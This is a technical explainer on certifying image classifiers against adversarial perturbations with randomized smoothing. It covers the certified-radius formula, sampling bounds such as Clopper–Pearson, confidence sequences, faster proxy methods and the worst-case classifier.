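# The general procedure for certifying robustness by randomized smoothing, and when its steps can be simplified

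## What has to be computed to certify a smoothed classifier?

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that small changes to an input cannot alter a classifier's answer. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a neural network that names the animal in a photograph. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each, counts each result as a vote, and answers with the most common class. The winning class's share of the votes is used to compute the certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input can change that answer. The calculation uses only the classifier's votes, so the method works for networks of any size and design.

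The need for such proofs became clear when *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that changes people can hardly see can make networks misclassify images. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. The best-known one, reproduced in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), is a picture of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after an unnoticeable alteration. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports this kind of error on the image network GoogLeNet after a change of 0.007 to each number in the image, about the smallest step that an ordinary digital image can record. The paper's explanation is that tiny changes add up, since in a linear model the total effect grows with the number of inputs, and a photograph has more than a hundred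 thousand of them.

Many defences followed, and most did not last. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on hiding the gradient, the slope that an attacker follows to find a damaging change. Other attacks can get around this. Evaluations then became stricter, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) still broke all thirteen defences it selected, even though nearly all of them had originally been tested against attacks designed for them. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) counted over thirty published defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective.

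A failed attack proves little, since a better one may succeed. A certificate is a proof that no change to the input below a stated size alters the classifier's answer. Exact certification methods determine, for each input and each size, whether a damaging change exists. As of 2019, they had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values inside a network), according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). Conservative methods, including smoothing, scale better because they may decline to certify an input that is in fact safe. Smoothing is no longer the only method that works at large scale, since *LipNeXt* (2026) certifies networks with billions of parameters without using randomness. However, LipNeXt has to limit how fast the network's output can change, which constrains how the network is built,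 whereas smoothing uses the network as it is.

### The objects in the calculation

The given network, called the base classifier $f$, takes an input $x$ of $d$ numbers and returns one class. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, so $d$ is 150,528. Smoothing adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to $x$, usually Gaussian noise that is independent in each coordinate with standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class $c$ that $f$ is most likely to return on $x+\varepsilon$, and the top-class probability $p$ is the probability that $f$ returns $c$. If $f$ returns "panda" on 99% of all possible noisy copies of a photograph, then $g$ returns "panda" and $p$ is 0.99.

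If an adversary adds a shift $\delta$ to the photograph, the noise is centred on $x+\delta$, and $f$ is evaluated at $x+\delta+\varepsilon$. When $\delta$ is small, the noisy copies of the original and shifted photographs largely overlap, so the vote that determines $g$'s answer changes little, even if $f$ gives completely different answers at $x$ and $x+\delta$. The certificate therefore covers $g$ but does not make $f$ any more robust.

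The size of a shift depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ0 norm counts the changed coordinates, the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) compares a small ℓ0 shift to a sticker in the camera's view, which changes a few pixels arbitrarily, and small shifts in the other norms to a change of lighting, which alters many pixels slightly. The table gives three shifts of a 224-by-224 colour image, with the 256 brightness levels scaled to run from 0 to 1.

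| Shift | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number changed by 255 levels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 numbers changed by 25 levels each | 100 | 9.8 | 0.98 | 0.098 |
| All 150,528 numbers changed by 1 level each | 150,528 | 590 | 1.5 | 0.004 |

A certificate of ℓ2 radius 1.0 thus narrowly covers the change to 100 numbers, but it does not cover the uniform one-level change, which is the size of the alteration that fooled GoogLeNet.

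### The certified radius as a formula

Only one fact about the base classifier enters the calculation: it returns $c$ with probability $p$ around $x$. To be safe, one has to allow for every classifier $h$ that fits this fact, and for every shift up to the size in question. The certified radius is the largest size at which the winning class still keeps more than half of the votes in the worst case:

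$$R=\sup\Big\{\,r:\ \min_{\|\delta\|\le r}\ \ \min_{h:\ \Pr[h(x+\varepsilon)=c]=p}\ \Pr[h(x+\delta+\varepsilon)=c]\ >\ \tfrac12\Big\}$$

The right-hand probability is the share of votes for $c$ after the shift. The inner minimum is over all classifiers $h$ with the observed $p$, including randomized ones, and the outer minimum is over the allowed shifts. Since $f$ is one of the classifiers $h$, its probability of returning $c$ under any allowed shift is at least this double minimum. If the double minimum exceeds one half, $g$ still returns $c$.

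The problem in this form comes from *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019). *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) poses it in terms of the other answers, for any noise and any set of shifts. It starts from their combined share, $1-p$, and finds the largest value that share can reach under any shift in the set. The prediction stands as long as that value is below one half.

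The threshold is one half because, with two classes, that is exactly where the vote flips. With more classes, a class can win with less than half of the votes, and the formula certifies nothing in those cases. A sharper rule would also need the probability of the strongest competitor, which is hard to estimate reliably when $f$ is a deep network. Yang and colleagues point out that many earlier papers state their theorems with a separate probability for the runner-up but usually set it to $1-p$ in their code, which leads back to the same condition.

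### Three stages and a search

Reading the formula from the inside out gives the general procedure.

1. The probability stage draws noise, runs the base classifier on the noisy copies and turns the number of votes for $c$ into a lower confidence bound, a number that lies below $p$ except with a small chosen failure probability $\alpha$.
2. The worst-classifier stage takes one particular shift and finds, among all classifiers with the given $p$, the one whose top-class probability falls lowest after it. The value to which it falls is the fixed-shift bound. A classical result on statistical tests, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies this classifier.
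3. The worst-shift stage looks for the shift of size at most $r$ that makes the fixed-shift bound smallest.

The probability stage can safely underestimate the true $p$. Lee and colleagues prove that the fixed-shift bound never falls when $p$ rises, so an underestimate can only make the radius smaller.

The last step is to find the largest $r$ that passes the test. Increasing $r$ keeps every shift already allowed and adds new ones, so the worst case can never improve. If some radius passes, every smaller radius therefore passes too, and bisection can find the largest. For example, with Gaussian noise of $\sigma=0.5$, the photograph with $p=0.99$, and shifts measured in the ℓ2 norm, the worst case at $r=1$ leaves the panda 63% of the votes, which passes. At $r=1.25$ it leaves 43%, which fails. At the midpoint, 1.125, it leaves 53%, which passes, so the largest radius lies between 1.125 and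 1.25, and further halvings converge to about 1.16. For Gaussian noise, a formula gives this value directly. For noise without a formula, the general method is to run the bisection, finding the worst classifier and the worst shift at each radius tried.

Only the probability stage runs the network, and it takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each image from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that, at that rate, the 50,000 images in the usual ImageNet test set would take over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Smaller samples are also common. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) use 2,000 runs per input in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* and still consider that too much computation for many uses.

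The worst-classifier and worst-shift stages depend only on the noise, the norm, the dimension $d$ and $p$. The network's weights affect them only through $p$. For the usual noises, the same is true of the image, because the noise has the same shape wherever it is centred. One can therefore compute in advance the smallest $p$ that suffices for each radius. Under the Gaussian noise of the example, a radius of 0.5 needs $p$ above 0.841, a radius of 1.0 needs 0.977 and a radius of 1.5 needs 0.9987. Certifying an image then means estimating $p$ and looking up the radius. For one discrete noise and the ℓ0 norm, Lee and colleagues needed about four days of computation for each radius and noise setting at ImageNet image size, but they had to do it only once because the resulting thresholds work for any model that takes images of that size.

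### One shift and a whole region

The worst-classifier and worst-shift stages are easy to confuse, and confusing them can produce false certificates. Lee and colleagues distinguish a point-wise certificate, which bounds the top-class probability at one neighbouring input, from a regional certificate, which holds for every input within the radius. The bound for a fixed shift is point-wise, so even when it is exact, it does not bound the probability under a different shift of the same size.

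A two-coordinate example, worked out from their analysis of uniform noise, shows the difference. Let the noise be uniform between −1 and 1 in each coordinate, so that the noisy copies fill a square, and let $p$ be 0.95. A shift moves the square, so part of the old square is lost. The worst-case classifier returns $c$ everywhere in the lost part, so the fixed-shift bound is 0.95 minus the share of the square that is lost. A shift of 0.5 in both coordinates has ℓ1 size 1 and loses 43.75% of the square. The bound is 0.5125, so the vote seems safe. A shift of 1 in a single coordinate also has ℓ1 size 1, but it loses half of the square, so the bound is 0.45 and the vote can flip. Testing only the diagonal shift would certify a radius of 1, but the true certified radius is 0.9.

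Yang and colleagues state that, in general, a calculation along one direction gives only an upper limit on the certified radius. The limit equals the radius when the noise and the norm are symmetric enough and the direction is well chosen. This holds for Gaussian noise with the ℓ2 norm, because both are the same in every direction.

### Sound, tight, and accurate

A computed radius is sound if it exceeds the true radius with probability at most $\alpha$, the stated failure rate. Cohen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.001, so each certificate has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong because of unlucky sampling. *LipNeXt* argues that even this rate rules out smoothing where a guarantee must be absolute, and that lowering it takes many more noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues' measurements weaken this objection, since their results changed little when they varied $\alpha$.

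Errors in the reasoning are worse than sampling errors because more samples cannot fix them. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) studies systems that discard some noisy copies, such as those on which the network is unsure, and count votes only among the rest. In one example, the usual calculation on the remaining votes gives a radius of 0.19, although the answer changes at a distance of 0.1. The paper corrects this by counting the discarded copies in the total, which gives exactly 0.1.

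A radius is tight if no method can certify a larger one from $p$ alone. Lecuyer and colleagues gave the first guarantee, and the first certified defence that worked on ImageNet. They used differential privacy, a technique that randomizes computations on a database so that changing one record barely changes the distribution of results. They treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, obtained a larger radius through Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Both arguments bound the effect of a shift by general inequalities, so their radii are smaller than they could be. Cohen and colleagues instead looked for the worst classifier with the given probabilities. For Gaussian noise and the ℓ2 norm, they proved their radius tight by showing that for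 any longer shift, some classifier with the same probabilities changes its vote.

Researchers compare whole systems by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. The best ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0, compared with 0.1% accuracy for random guessing. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of class and is not evidence that the class is right. For example, a classifier that gives every input the same label would receive a certificate for every input. Certified accuracy guards against this on a test set, where the correct labels are known. A system in use has no such labels, and an input that an attacker has already altered can also receive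 a certificate.

Even when a certified radius is tight, a given network may remain robust beyond it. Lee and colleagues checked this on black-and-white images of handwritten digits, which are small enough to try every possible change of one or two pixels. For one changed pixel, their smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 92.1%, while the true figure, found by exhaustive search, was 95.4%. For two changed pixels, the certified accuracy was 77.4% and the true figure was 92.6%.

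## How is the winning class's probability bounded from samples?

No formula gives the top-class probability $p$ of a neural network, so one has to estimate it from the votes on noisy copies. (With some discrete noises, one can run every possible copy and count exactly.) The raw share of votes is not safe to use, because $p$ may be slightly lower. If the network returns "panda" on 95% of the copies drawn, a radius based on 95% could be too large. Most work since 2019 therefore computes a lower confidence bound on $p$ with CERTIFY, a procedure published by Cohen and colleagues.

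### Guess the class, then count again

CERTIFY needs two sample sizes and a failure probability $\alpha$. Cohen and colleagues normally use 100 copies, 100,000 copies and 0.001.

1. Draw 100 noisy copies, run the base classifier on each, and take the most frequent class as a guess.
2. Draw 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many of them the classifier assigns to the guessed class.
3. Turn this count into a lower confidence bound $\underline{p}$.
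4. If $\underline{p}$ is above one half, return the class and its radius. For Gaussian noise the radius is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If $\underline{p}$ is one half or less, abstain.

With probability at least $1-\alpha$, CERTIFY either abstains or returns a correct class and radius. It can return a wrong result only if $\underline{p}$ is above the guessed class's true probability. Otherwise, when $\underline{p}$ exceeds one half, the base classifier assigns the guessed class to most noisy copies, so that class is the smoothed classifier's answer. The guarantee doesn't require the guess to be right. A wrong guess almost always produces a bound below one half, and the procedure then abstains, so 100 copies are enough for step 1.

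The failure probability $\alpha$ applies to each input separately. Across the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, up to ten certificates could be wrong on average. Cohen and colleagues therefore call their results approximate certified accuracy, though they find the difference from exact certified accuracy negligible when $\alpha$ is small.

The second sample must be new because the class that wins a count probably received more votes than its true probability would give on average. Suppose two classes each have a probability of exactly one half, so no radius is justified. For a class named before the count, the bound exceeds one half with probability at most 0.001. If the class is named after the count, an unusually high count for either class produces a certificate, which doubles the risk. The bound can fail far more often when there are many classes. With 1,000 equally likely classes and 100,000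 votes, each class gets 100 votes on average, but the top class gets about 130. A bound computed from the top class's votes exceeds that class's true probability about 60% of the time, rather than 0.1%. Choosing the noise level for an image after looking at its votes introduces a similar bias.

Researchers still use the two-sample design. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting the fingerprints that software uses to recognise copies of an image, follows the same steps and computes the same bound.

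### The Clopper–Pearson bound

Each noisy copy is an independent trial that returns the guessed class with probability $p$, like a toss of a biased coin. The number of votes $k$ among $n$ copies therefore has a binomial distribution. Clopper and Pearson showed in 1934 how to turn such a count into a bound. For every candidate value $q$, one computes the chance of seeing $k$ or more votes if $q$ were the true probability. The lower bound is the smallest $q$ for which this chance exceeds $\alpha$:

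$$\underline{p}=\inf\{\,q:\ \Pr[\mathrm{Binomial}(n,q)\ge k]>\alpha\,\}$$

This bound can exceed the true $p$ only when the count is so high that, under the true $p$, a count at least that high has probability at most $\alpha$. Such counts together have probability at most $\alpha$, so the bound exceeds $p$ with probability at most $\alpha$.

The bound is the $\alpha$-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n-k+1$, which standard software computes in one call. The code of Cohen and colleagues uses a library function that returns a two-sided interval and splits the failure probability evenly between the two ends. The code keeps only the lower end, so it passes $2\alpha$ to the function.

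Suppose the classifier returns "panda" for 95,000 of 100,000 noisy copies. If the true probability were 0.9478, there would be about one chance in a thousand of a count at least that high, so the lower bound is 0.9478. With $\sigma=0.5$, the radius is 0.812. A true probability of 0.95 would give 0.822, so sampling uncertainty reduces the radius by about 1%.

The table shows the bound and the Gaussian radius at $\alpha=0.001$ for a class that receives 95% of the votes and for one that receives all of them.

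| Noisy copies | Bound, 95% of votes | Radius | Bound, all votes | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.845 | 1.01σ | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.925 | 1.44σ | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.943 | 1.58σ | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.948 | 1.62σ | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

If the winning class gets 95% of the votes, the radius at 10,000 copies is close to its limit of 1.64σ. With a unanimous vote, the radius keeps growing as copies are added, because it depends on how far $p$ is from 1, and showing that a probability is extremely close to 1 takes many copies.

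### The ceiling on a unanimous vote

When all $n$ copies agree, the bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$, the value of $q$ at which the chance of a unanimous vote, $q^n$, equals $\alpha$. This is the highest bound that $n$ copies can give. A classifier that returns "panda" for every image has an infinite true radius, but it gets a certified radius of only 3.81σ from 100,000 copies and 4.35σ from a million. Cohen and colleagues write that a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 samples, but their formula gives about 218,000.

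The ceiling explains why plots of certified accuracy fall abruptly to zero at some radius. For $\sigma=0.5$ and 100,000 copies, the drop comes at 1.91. Cohen and colleagues' summary table lists $\sigma=0.5$ beside a certified accuracy of 19% at radius 2.0, which must be a slip, since that radius is above the ceiling. Larger radii require more noise, which lowers accuracy. Their ImageNet classifier is right on 67% of unaltered images at $\sigma=0.25$ and on 44% at $\sigma=1$.

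Small radii are much cheaper. Ten unanimous votes give a bound of $0.001^{1/10}=0.501$, which is just enough for a positive radius.

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image and 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image on a single NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics processor. They certified only 500 ImageNet images.

Returning the smoothed classifier's answer without a radius takes far less computation. A second procedure, PREDICT, does this by comparing the two leading classes and abstaining unless chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. With 100 noisy copies, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image and abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. The certified radius does not rule out abstentions. An attacker who stays just inside the radius may be able to bring the vote close to a tie, and PREDICT then abstains often, though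 it rarely returns a wrong class.

### What the runner-up is worth

CERTIFY counts the votes for one class and treats all the others as a single rival. The Gaussian radius has a more general form, in which $p_A$ is the probability of the winning class and $p_B$ that of the runner-up:

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Setting $p_B=1-p_A$ turns this into $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The substitution is safe because the runner-up can never have more than all the remaining probability.

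The substitution loses nothing when two classes share all the votes, but it loses a lot when the other votes are spread over many classes. Suppose "panda" has a probability of 0.60 and no other class has more than 0.10. The general formula gives a radius of 0.77σ, and the simplified one gives 0.25σ. If "panda" has 0.45 and no other class has more than 0.10, "panda" still wins and the general formula gives 0.58σ, but CERTIFY abstains. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) compares the two on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=1$ and reports an average certified radius of 0.50 with the simplification and 0.61 without it.

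The general formula requires a lower bound for one class and an upper bound for its strongest rival that hold at the same time. The simplest way to get them is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the failure probability equally among all the classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a total failure probability of one thousandth leaves one millionth for each class. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) shows that this correction helps when the votes are spread out and hurts when they are concentrated. With a unanimous vote over 10,000 copies, it lowers the largest certifiable radius from 3.20σ to 2.99σ.

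The remedy is to merge classes before counting. A first sample of 100 copies identifies the top two classes, and all other classes go into one group. While the group has more votes than the second class, its most popular member is moved into a separate category. The method then draws a new, larger sample, computes a lower bound for the leader and an upper bound for each other category, and uses the highest upper bound as $p_B$. The bound remains valid because a group's probability is at least that of any of its members. On ImageNet the method usually ended with three to five categories, so the failure probability was divided by three to five instead of 1,000. This brings the largest certifiable radius, reached when all copies receive the same class, back to about 3.15σ. In experiments with 10,000 copies per image, the method's certified accuracy was close to that of the better of the two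 simpler methods, and higher than both in some intermediate cases, without additional runs of the network.

The two papers disagree about how many parts the failure probability $\alpha$ must be divided into. Voráček uses two, half for the leader's lower bound and half for an upper bound on the class with the second-most votes. Delattre and colleagues call this an error, because the bounds for different classes depend on one another, and they give a counterexample in which the intervals fail together too often. Their objection does not apply if the leader was already chosen using an earlier sample. The strongest rival, meaning the one with the highest true probability, cannot have more votes than the most-voted rival. Since an upper bound grows with the number of votes, the bound computed from the most-voted rival is at least as high as the strongest rival's own bound. Only the leader's lower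 bound and the strongest rival's upper bound can then fail, each with probability at most $\alpha/2$.

### Using the whole failure probability

The Clopper–Pearson bound often fails with probability below $\alpha$, so it is lower than necessary. The vote count from $n$ samples can take only $n+1$ values, so there are only $n+1$ possible bounds. Voráček gives an example with two samples and $\alpha=0.05$, where the bound is 0, 0.025 or 0.224, depending on whether the class gets zero, one or two votes. If the true probability is 0.9, the bound never fails, and the 5% allowance for error goes unused. With 100,000 copies, the bound also never fails when $p$ is above the ceiling of 0.999931, where the Gaussian radius is most sensitive to $p$.

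His solution is to add one random number. Let $W$ be uniform between 0 and 1, drawn independently of the votes. The new bound is

$$\underline{p}_W=\inf\{\,q:\ \Pr[\mathrm{Binomial}(n,q)>k]+W\,\Pr[\mathrm{Binomial}(n,q)=k]>\alpha\,\}$$

Setting $W=1$ gives the ordinary bound, and any smaller $W$ gives a higher one. Averaged over the votes and $W$, the randomized bound exceeds the winning class's true probability with probability exactly $\alpha$.

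No valid bound is better than the randomized bound at ruling out values that are too low. To prove this, Voráček treats a bound as a test, where excluding a candidate $q$ means rejecting the hypothesis that the true probability is $q$. A valid bound rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, among tests that meet this limit, the one that most often rejects $q$ when the true probability is some higher $p$ rejects when the vote count is high and decides at random whether to reject at the borderline count. The randomized bound performs exactly this test for every $q$.

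For a unanimous vote the bound becomes $(\alpha/W)^{1/n}$, so the ceiling is no longer fixed. With 100,000 copies the median radius rises only from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. About 2.4% of unanimous votes give a radius above 4σ, and one in a thousand gives an infinite radius, because $W$ falls below $\alpha$. These rare large gains use up the errors that the guarantee permits. The guarantee also requires drawing $W$ only once, rather than repeatedly and keeping the best result.

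### Stopping when the answer is clear

CERTIFY always draws 100,000 copies, even if the result becomes obvious much earlier. In one of Voráček's examples, the true probability is 0.5 and the question is whether it exceeds 0.4. After 1,000 samples, the chance of a wrong decision is about two in a billion. But checking an ordinary bound as the votes arrive and stopping when convenient is not allowed, because each check is another chance for the bound to be wrong. Adding more copies after a disappointing result is not allowed either, because the first bound has already used up the failure probability.

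A confidence sequence gives an interval after every vote, and with probability at least $1-\alpha$ all the intervals contain $p$ simultaneously. The guarantee therefore holds even if we check the interval after every vote and stop whenever we like. Voráček builds these sequences in two ways.

One construction recomputes the ordinary interval only when the number of votes reaches a power of two. The $k$-th computation gets a failure probability of $\alpha/(k(k+1))$, and these shares add up to $\alpha$. After $t$ votes, the width of the interval is at most a constant times

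$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\alpha)+\log\log t}{t}}$$

The $\log\log t$ term appears because the bound must hold whenever sampling stops. It grows extremely slowly, and no confidence sequence can avoid it. Recomputing the bound after every vote would give a larger term, $\log t$, because the failure probability would have to be split across far more computations.

The other construction uses an imaginary gambler. For each candidate $q$, the gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on whether each vote will go to the guessed class, at odds that would be fair if $q$ were the true probability. After $t$ votes, of which $H$ went to the class, the gambler stakes a share $\hat q=(H+\tfrac12)/(t+1)$ of the money on the class and the rest against it. If $q$ is the true probability, the chance that the money ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, by Ville's inequality. One can therefore discard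 $q$ as soon as the money reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 1,000 for $\alpha=0.001$. These shares do not depend on $q$, so the same sequence of bets can be used for every candidate. The surviving candidates form an interval, and bisection finds its ends.

For the candidate $q=0.5$ and a classifier that always returns "panda", the gambler has 660 units after 12 votes and 1,270 after 13, which is enough to conclude that $p$ exceeds one half. With a sample size fixed in advance, the same conclusion takes ten votes, so being free to stop at any time takes three more votes here.

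To certify a particular radius, one draws copies until the interval lies entirely above or entirely below the probability that radius requires. Voráček measured the average number of copies per image on CIFAR-10 with $\sigma=1$ and $\alpha=0.001$. He compared this with a 2022 method by Horváth and colleagues that tries 100, 1,000, 10,000 and finally 120,000 copies and gives each attempt a quarter of the failure probability.

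| Radius to certify | Four fixed sizes | Powers-of-two sequence | Betting sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| 2.0 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |

In the experiment, the powers-of-two sequence increased the sample by 10% between computations instead of doubling it. With a retrained network, the savings at radius 0.5 were smaller. Betting used 2,206 copies, while the four fixed sizes used 4,150. All these figures are far below 100,000.

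*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) timed the betting sequence against the standard procedure on a newer NVIDIA A100 processor. The betting sequence reduced the time for an ImageNet image from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds and for a CIFAR-10 image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds. Certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 hardly changed, at 45.6% against 45.4% on ImageNet. The standard procedure was still slow on the faster hardware, though this test used a vision transformer, a different network from the one in 2019.

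Early stopping keeps the full guarantee for each input but doesn't determine the exact size of the radius. Sampling ends once the chosen radius is settled, even though a larger one may have been provable.

### Replacing the votes

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, by Lin and colleagues, runs the network once on the unaltered input instead of running it on noisy copies. It also computes how the network's internal features respond to tiny changes in that input. It treats this response as linear, so Gaussian noise in the image becomes approximately Gaussian noise in the scores that the network assigns to the classes. The calculation also includes some uncertainty about the weights of the last layer. The Laplace bridge formula then converts the noisy scores into a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of class probabilities. The method draws 100,000 lists from it, counts how often the leading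 class has the highest probability, and puts that count into the Clopper–Pearson formula. Drawing from a Dirichlet distribution takes little computation compared with running a network.

An ImageNet image took 10.8 seconds and a CIFAR-10 image took 0.7 seconds. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-cost computer, a compact network took 1.4 seconds per image instead of 691 seconds.

Lin and colleagues' argument that the method preserves the formal guarantee has a gap. The Clopper–Pearson bound here covers the probability that the leading class wins under the Dirichlet distribution, but the certificate needs a bound on $p$, the probability that the real network returns that class on a real noisy copy. Their theorem limits the distance between the Dirichlet distribution and the one it replaces, but only up to an unspecified constant and for small variations in the scores. It does not limit the error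 of treating the network as linear. The radius formula also assumes that the same classifier labels every noisy copy, whereas the linear approximation changes from input to input.

The paper's own experiments used networks trained without noise, which usually fail on noisy images. For CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.5$, ordinary sampling certified the correct class at radius 0 for 8.4% of the test images, while Laplace-Bridged Smoothing did so for 85.4%. With 100,000 real votes, ordinary sampling misses almost no image on which the correct class has a clear majority, so for about three quarters of the images Laplace-Bridged Smoothing reports a majority that the noisy votes do not show. On ImageNet, the certified shares were 0.4% and 67.0%. The computed radii are therefore estimates and do not certify the smoothed classifier.

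Proxy certificates, which Zargarbashi and colleagues proposed in 2026, also replace most of the runs, but the proposal is explicit about which guarantee it weakens. A proxy is a test that takes little compute and approves or rejects an input, for instance by checking whether the network's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. To set the threshold, one runs the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled inputs and chooses the lowest $\lambda$ at which the proxy wrongly approves few enough of the inputs that fail.

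The threshold must also allow for an attacker who changes the input after the calibration. A shift can make approval of the noisy copy more likely, and the smoothing bound limits by how much. For Gaussian noise, a false-approval rate of at most $\alpha$ after any shift of ℓ2 size $r$ requires a rate before the shift of at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\sigma=0.5$, this rate is 1.6% for a radius of 0.25, 0.4% for 0.5 and 0.08% for 0.75. The calibration rule counts one extra false approval as a precaution, so 500 inputs cannot establish a rate below 0.2%. That is too high for radius 0.75, so the basic version certified nothing at that radius on ImageNet, where ordinary smoothing with 2,000 runs certified 46% of the images. A version that uses up to 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration input can reach that radius.

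At the smaller radius of 0.14, the proxy approved 56% of ImageNet images, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing. It needed 51 runs of the network per image, 50 to determine the class and one to decide on approval, while ordinary smoothing needed 2,000. Running the full certificate on every input that the proxy rejected raised the approval rate to 72%, at an average of 829 runs per image. That rate exceeds the 70% of ordinary smoothing only because it includes the proxy's false approvals, which made up 2.3% of the images.

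The meaning of $\alpha$ changes as well. In CERTIFY, it is the risk of unlucky sampling for each input, including one chosen by an attacker. For a proxy certificate, it is an average over future inputs, and Zargarbashi and colleagues set it to 5% instead of 0.1%. On average, at most that share of inputs will be both approved and successfully attacked, provided that the original inputs come from the same source as the calibration set. The rate can be higher for some classes or kinds of image, so an attacker who can choose the starting images may concentrate on those where the proxy is wrong most often. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for tasks that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs deserve a full certificate. *RRISE* makes a similar trade-off, with a trained model that predicts the smoothed classifier's probabilities and a calibration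 step that covers the resulting radius.

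## Which classifier is the worst one that fits the bound?

The worst-classifier stage starts from the lower bound on $p$ obtained by sampling. For a given shift $\delta$, it finds the classifier whose $p$ equals that bound and whose share of votes for $c$ is lowest after the shift. Infinitely many classifiers have that $p$, but a simple rule identifies the worst one.

Each noisy picture $z$ has probability $\mu(z)$ before the shift and $\mu_\delta(z)$ after it (densities, if the noise is continuous). A qualifying classifier must return $c$ on pictures whose probabilities before the shift add up to $p$. Its share of votes for $c$ after the shift is the sum of those pictures' new probabilities. The worst classifier therefore returns $c$ on the pictures whose new probability is smallest relative to the old one, until the old probabilities add up to $p$.

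*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) treats finding the worst classifier as a fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable mix of divisible goods, such as flour. The solution is to take the goods with the highest value per kilogram first. Similarly, to construct the worst classifier, we assign $c$ to points $z$ in increasing order of the likelihood ratio $\mu_\delta(z)/\mu(z)$ until the quota is full. The ratio at which we stop is the threshold $\kappa$.

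### Why no other classifier is worse

Suppose two noisy pictures, A and B, each have probability 0.01 before the shift. After it, A has probability 0.002 and B has 0.03. If a classifier returns "panda" on B but not on A, swapping the two answers keeps $p$ the same but lowers the probability of "panda" after the shift by 0.028, so the original classifier was not the worst. A worse classifier exists as long as such a swap is possible. Swaps are impossible only when every picture labeled "panda" has a ratio no higher than that of any other picture, where the ratio is the picture's probability after the shift divided by its probability before.

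The full proof makes all the swaps at once. Let $h(z)$ be the probability that some classifier returns $c$ on $z$, and let $h^*$ be the threshold classifier, which returns $c$ when the ratio is below $\kappa$ and another class when it is above. For every picture $z$,

$$\big(h(z)-h^*(z)\big)\big(\mu_\delta(z)-\kappa\,\mu(z)\big)\ \ge\ 0$$

When the ratio is below $\kappa$, $h^*(z)$ is 1, so neither factor is positive. When the ratio is above $\kappa$, $h^*(z)$ is 0, so neither factor is negative. When the ratio equals $\kappa$, the right-hand factor is zero. Adding up over all pictures gives

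$$P_\delta(h)-P_\delta(h^*)\ \ge\ \kappa\,\big(P(h)-P(h^*)\big)$$

where $P$ is the probability of returning $c$ before the shift and $P_\delta$ the probability after it. If both classifiers have the same $p$, the right side is zero, and $h$ keeps at least as many votes as $h^*$.

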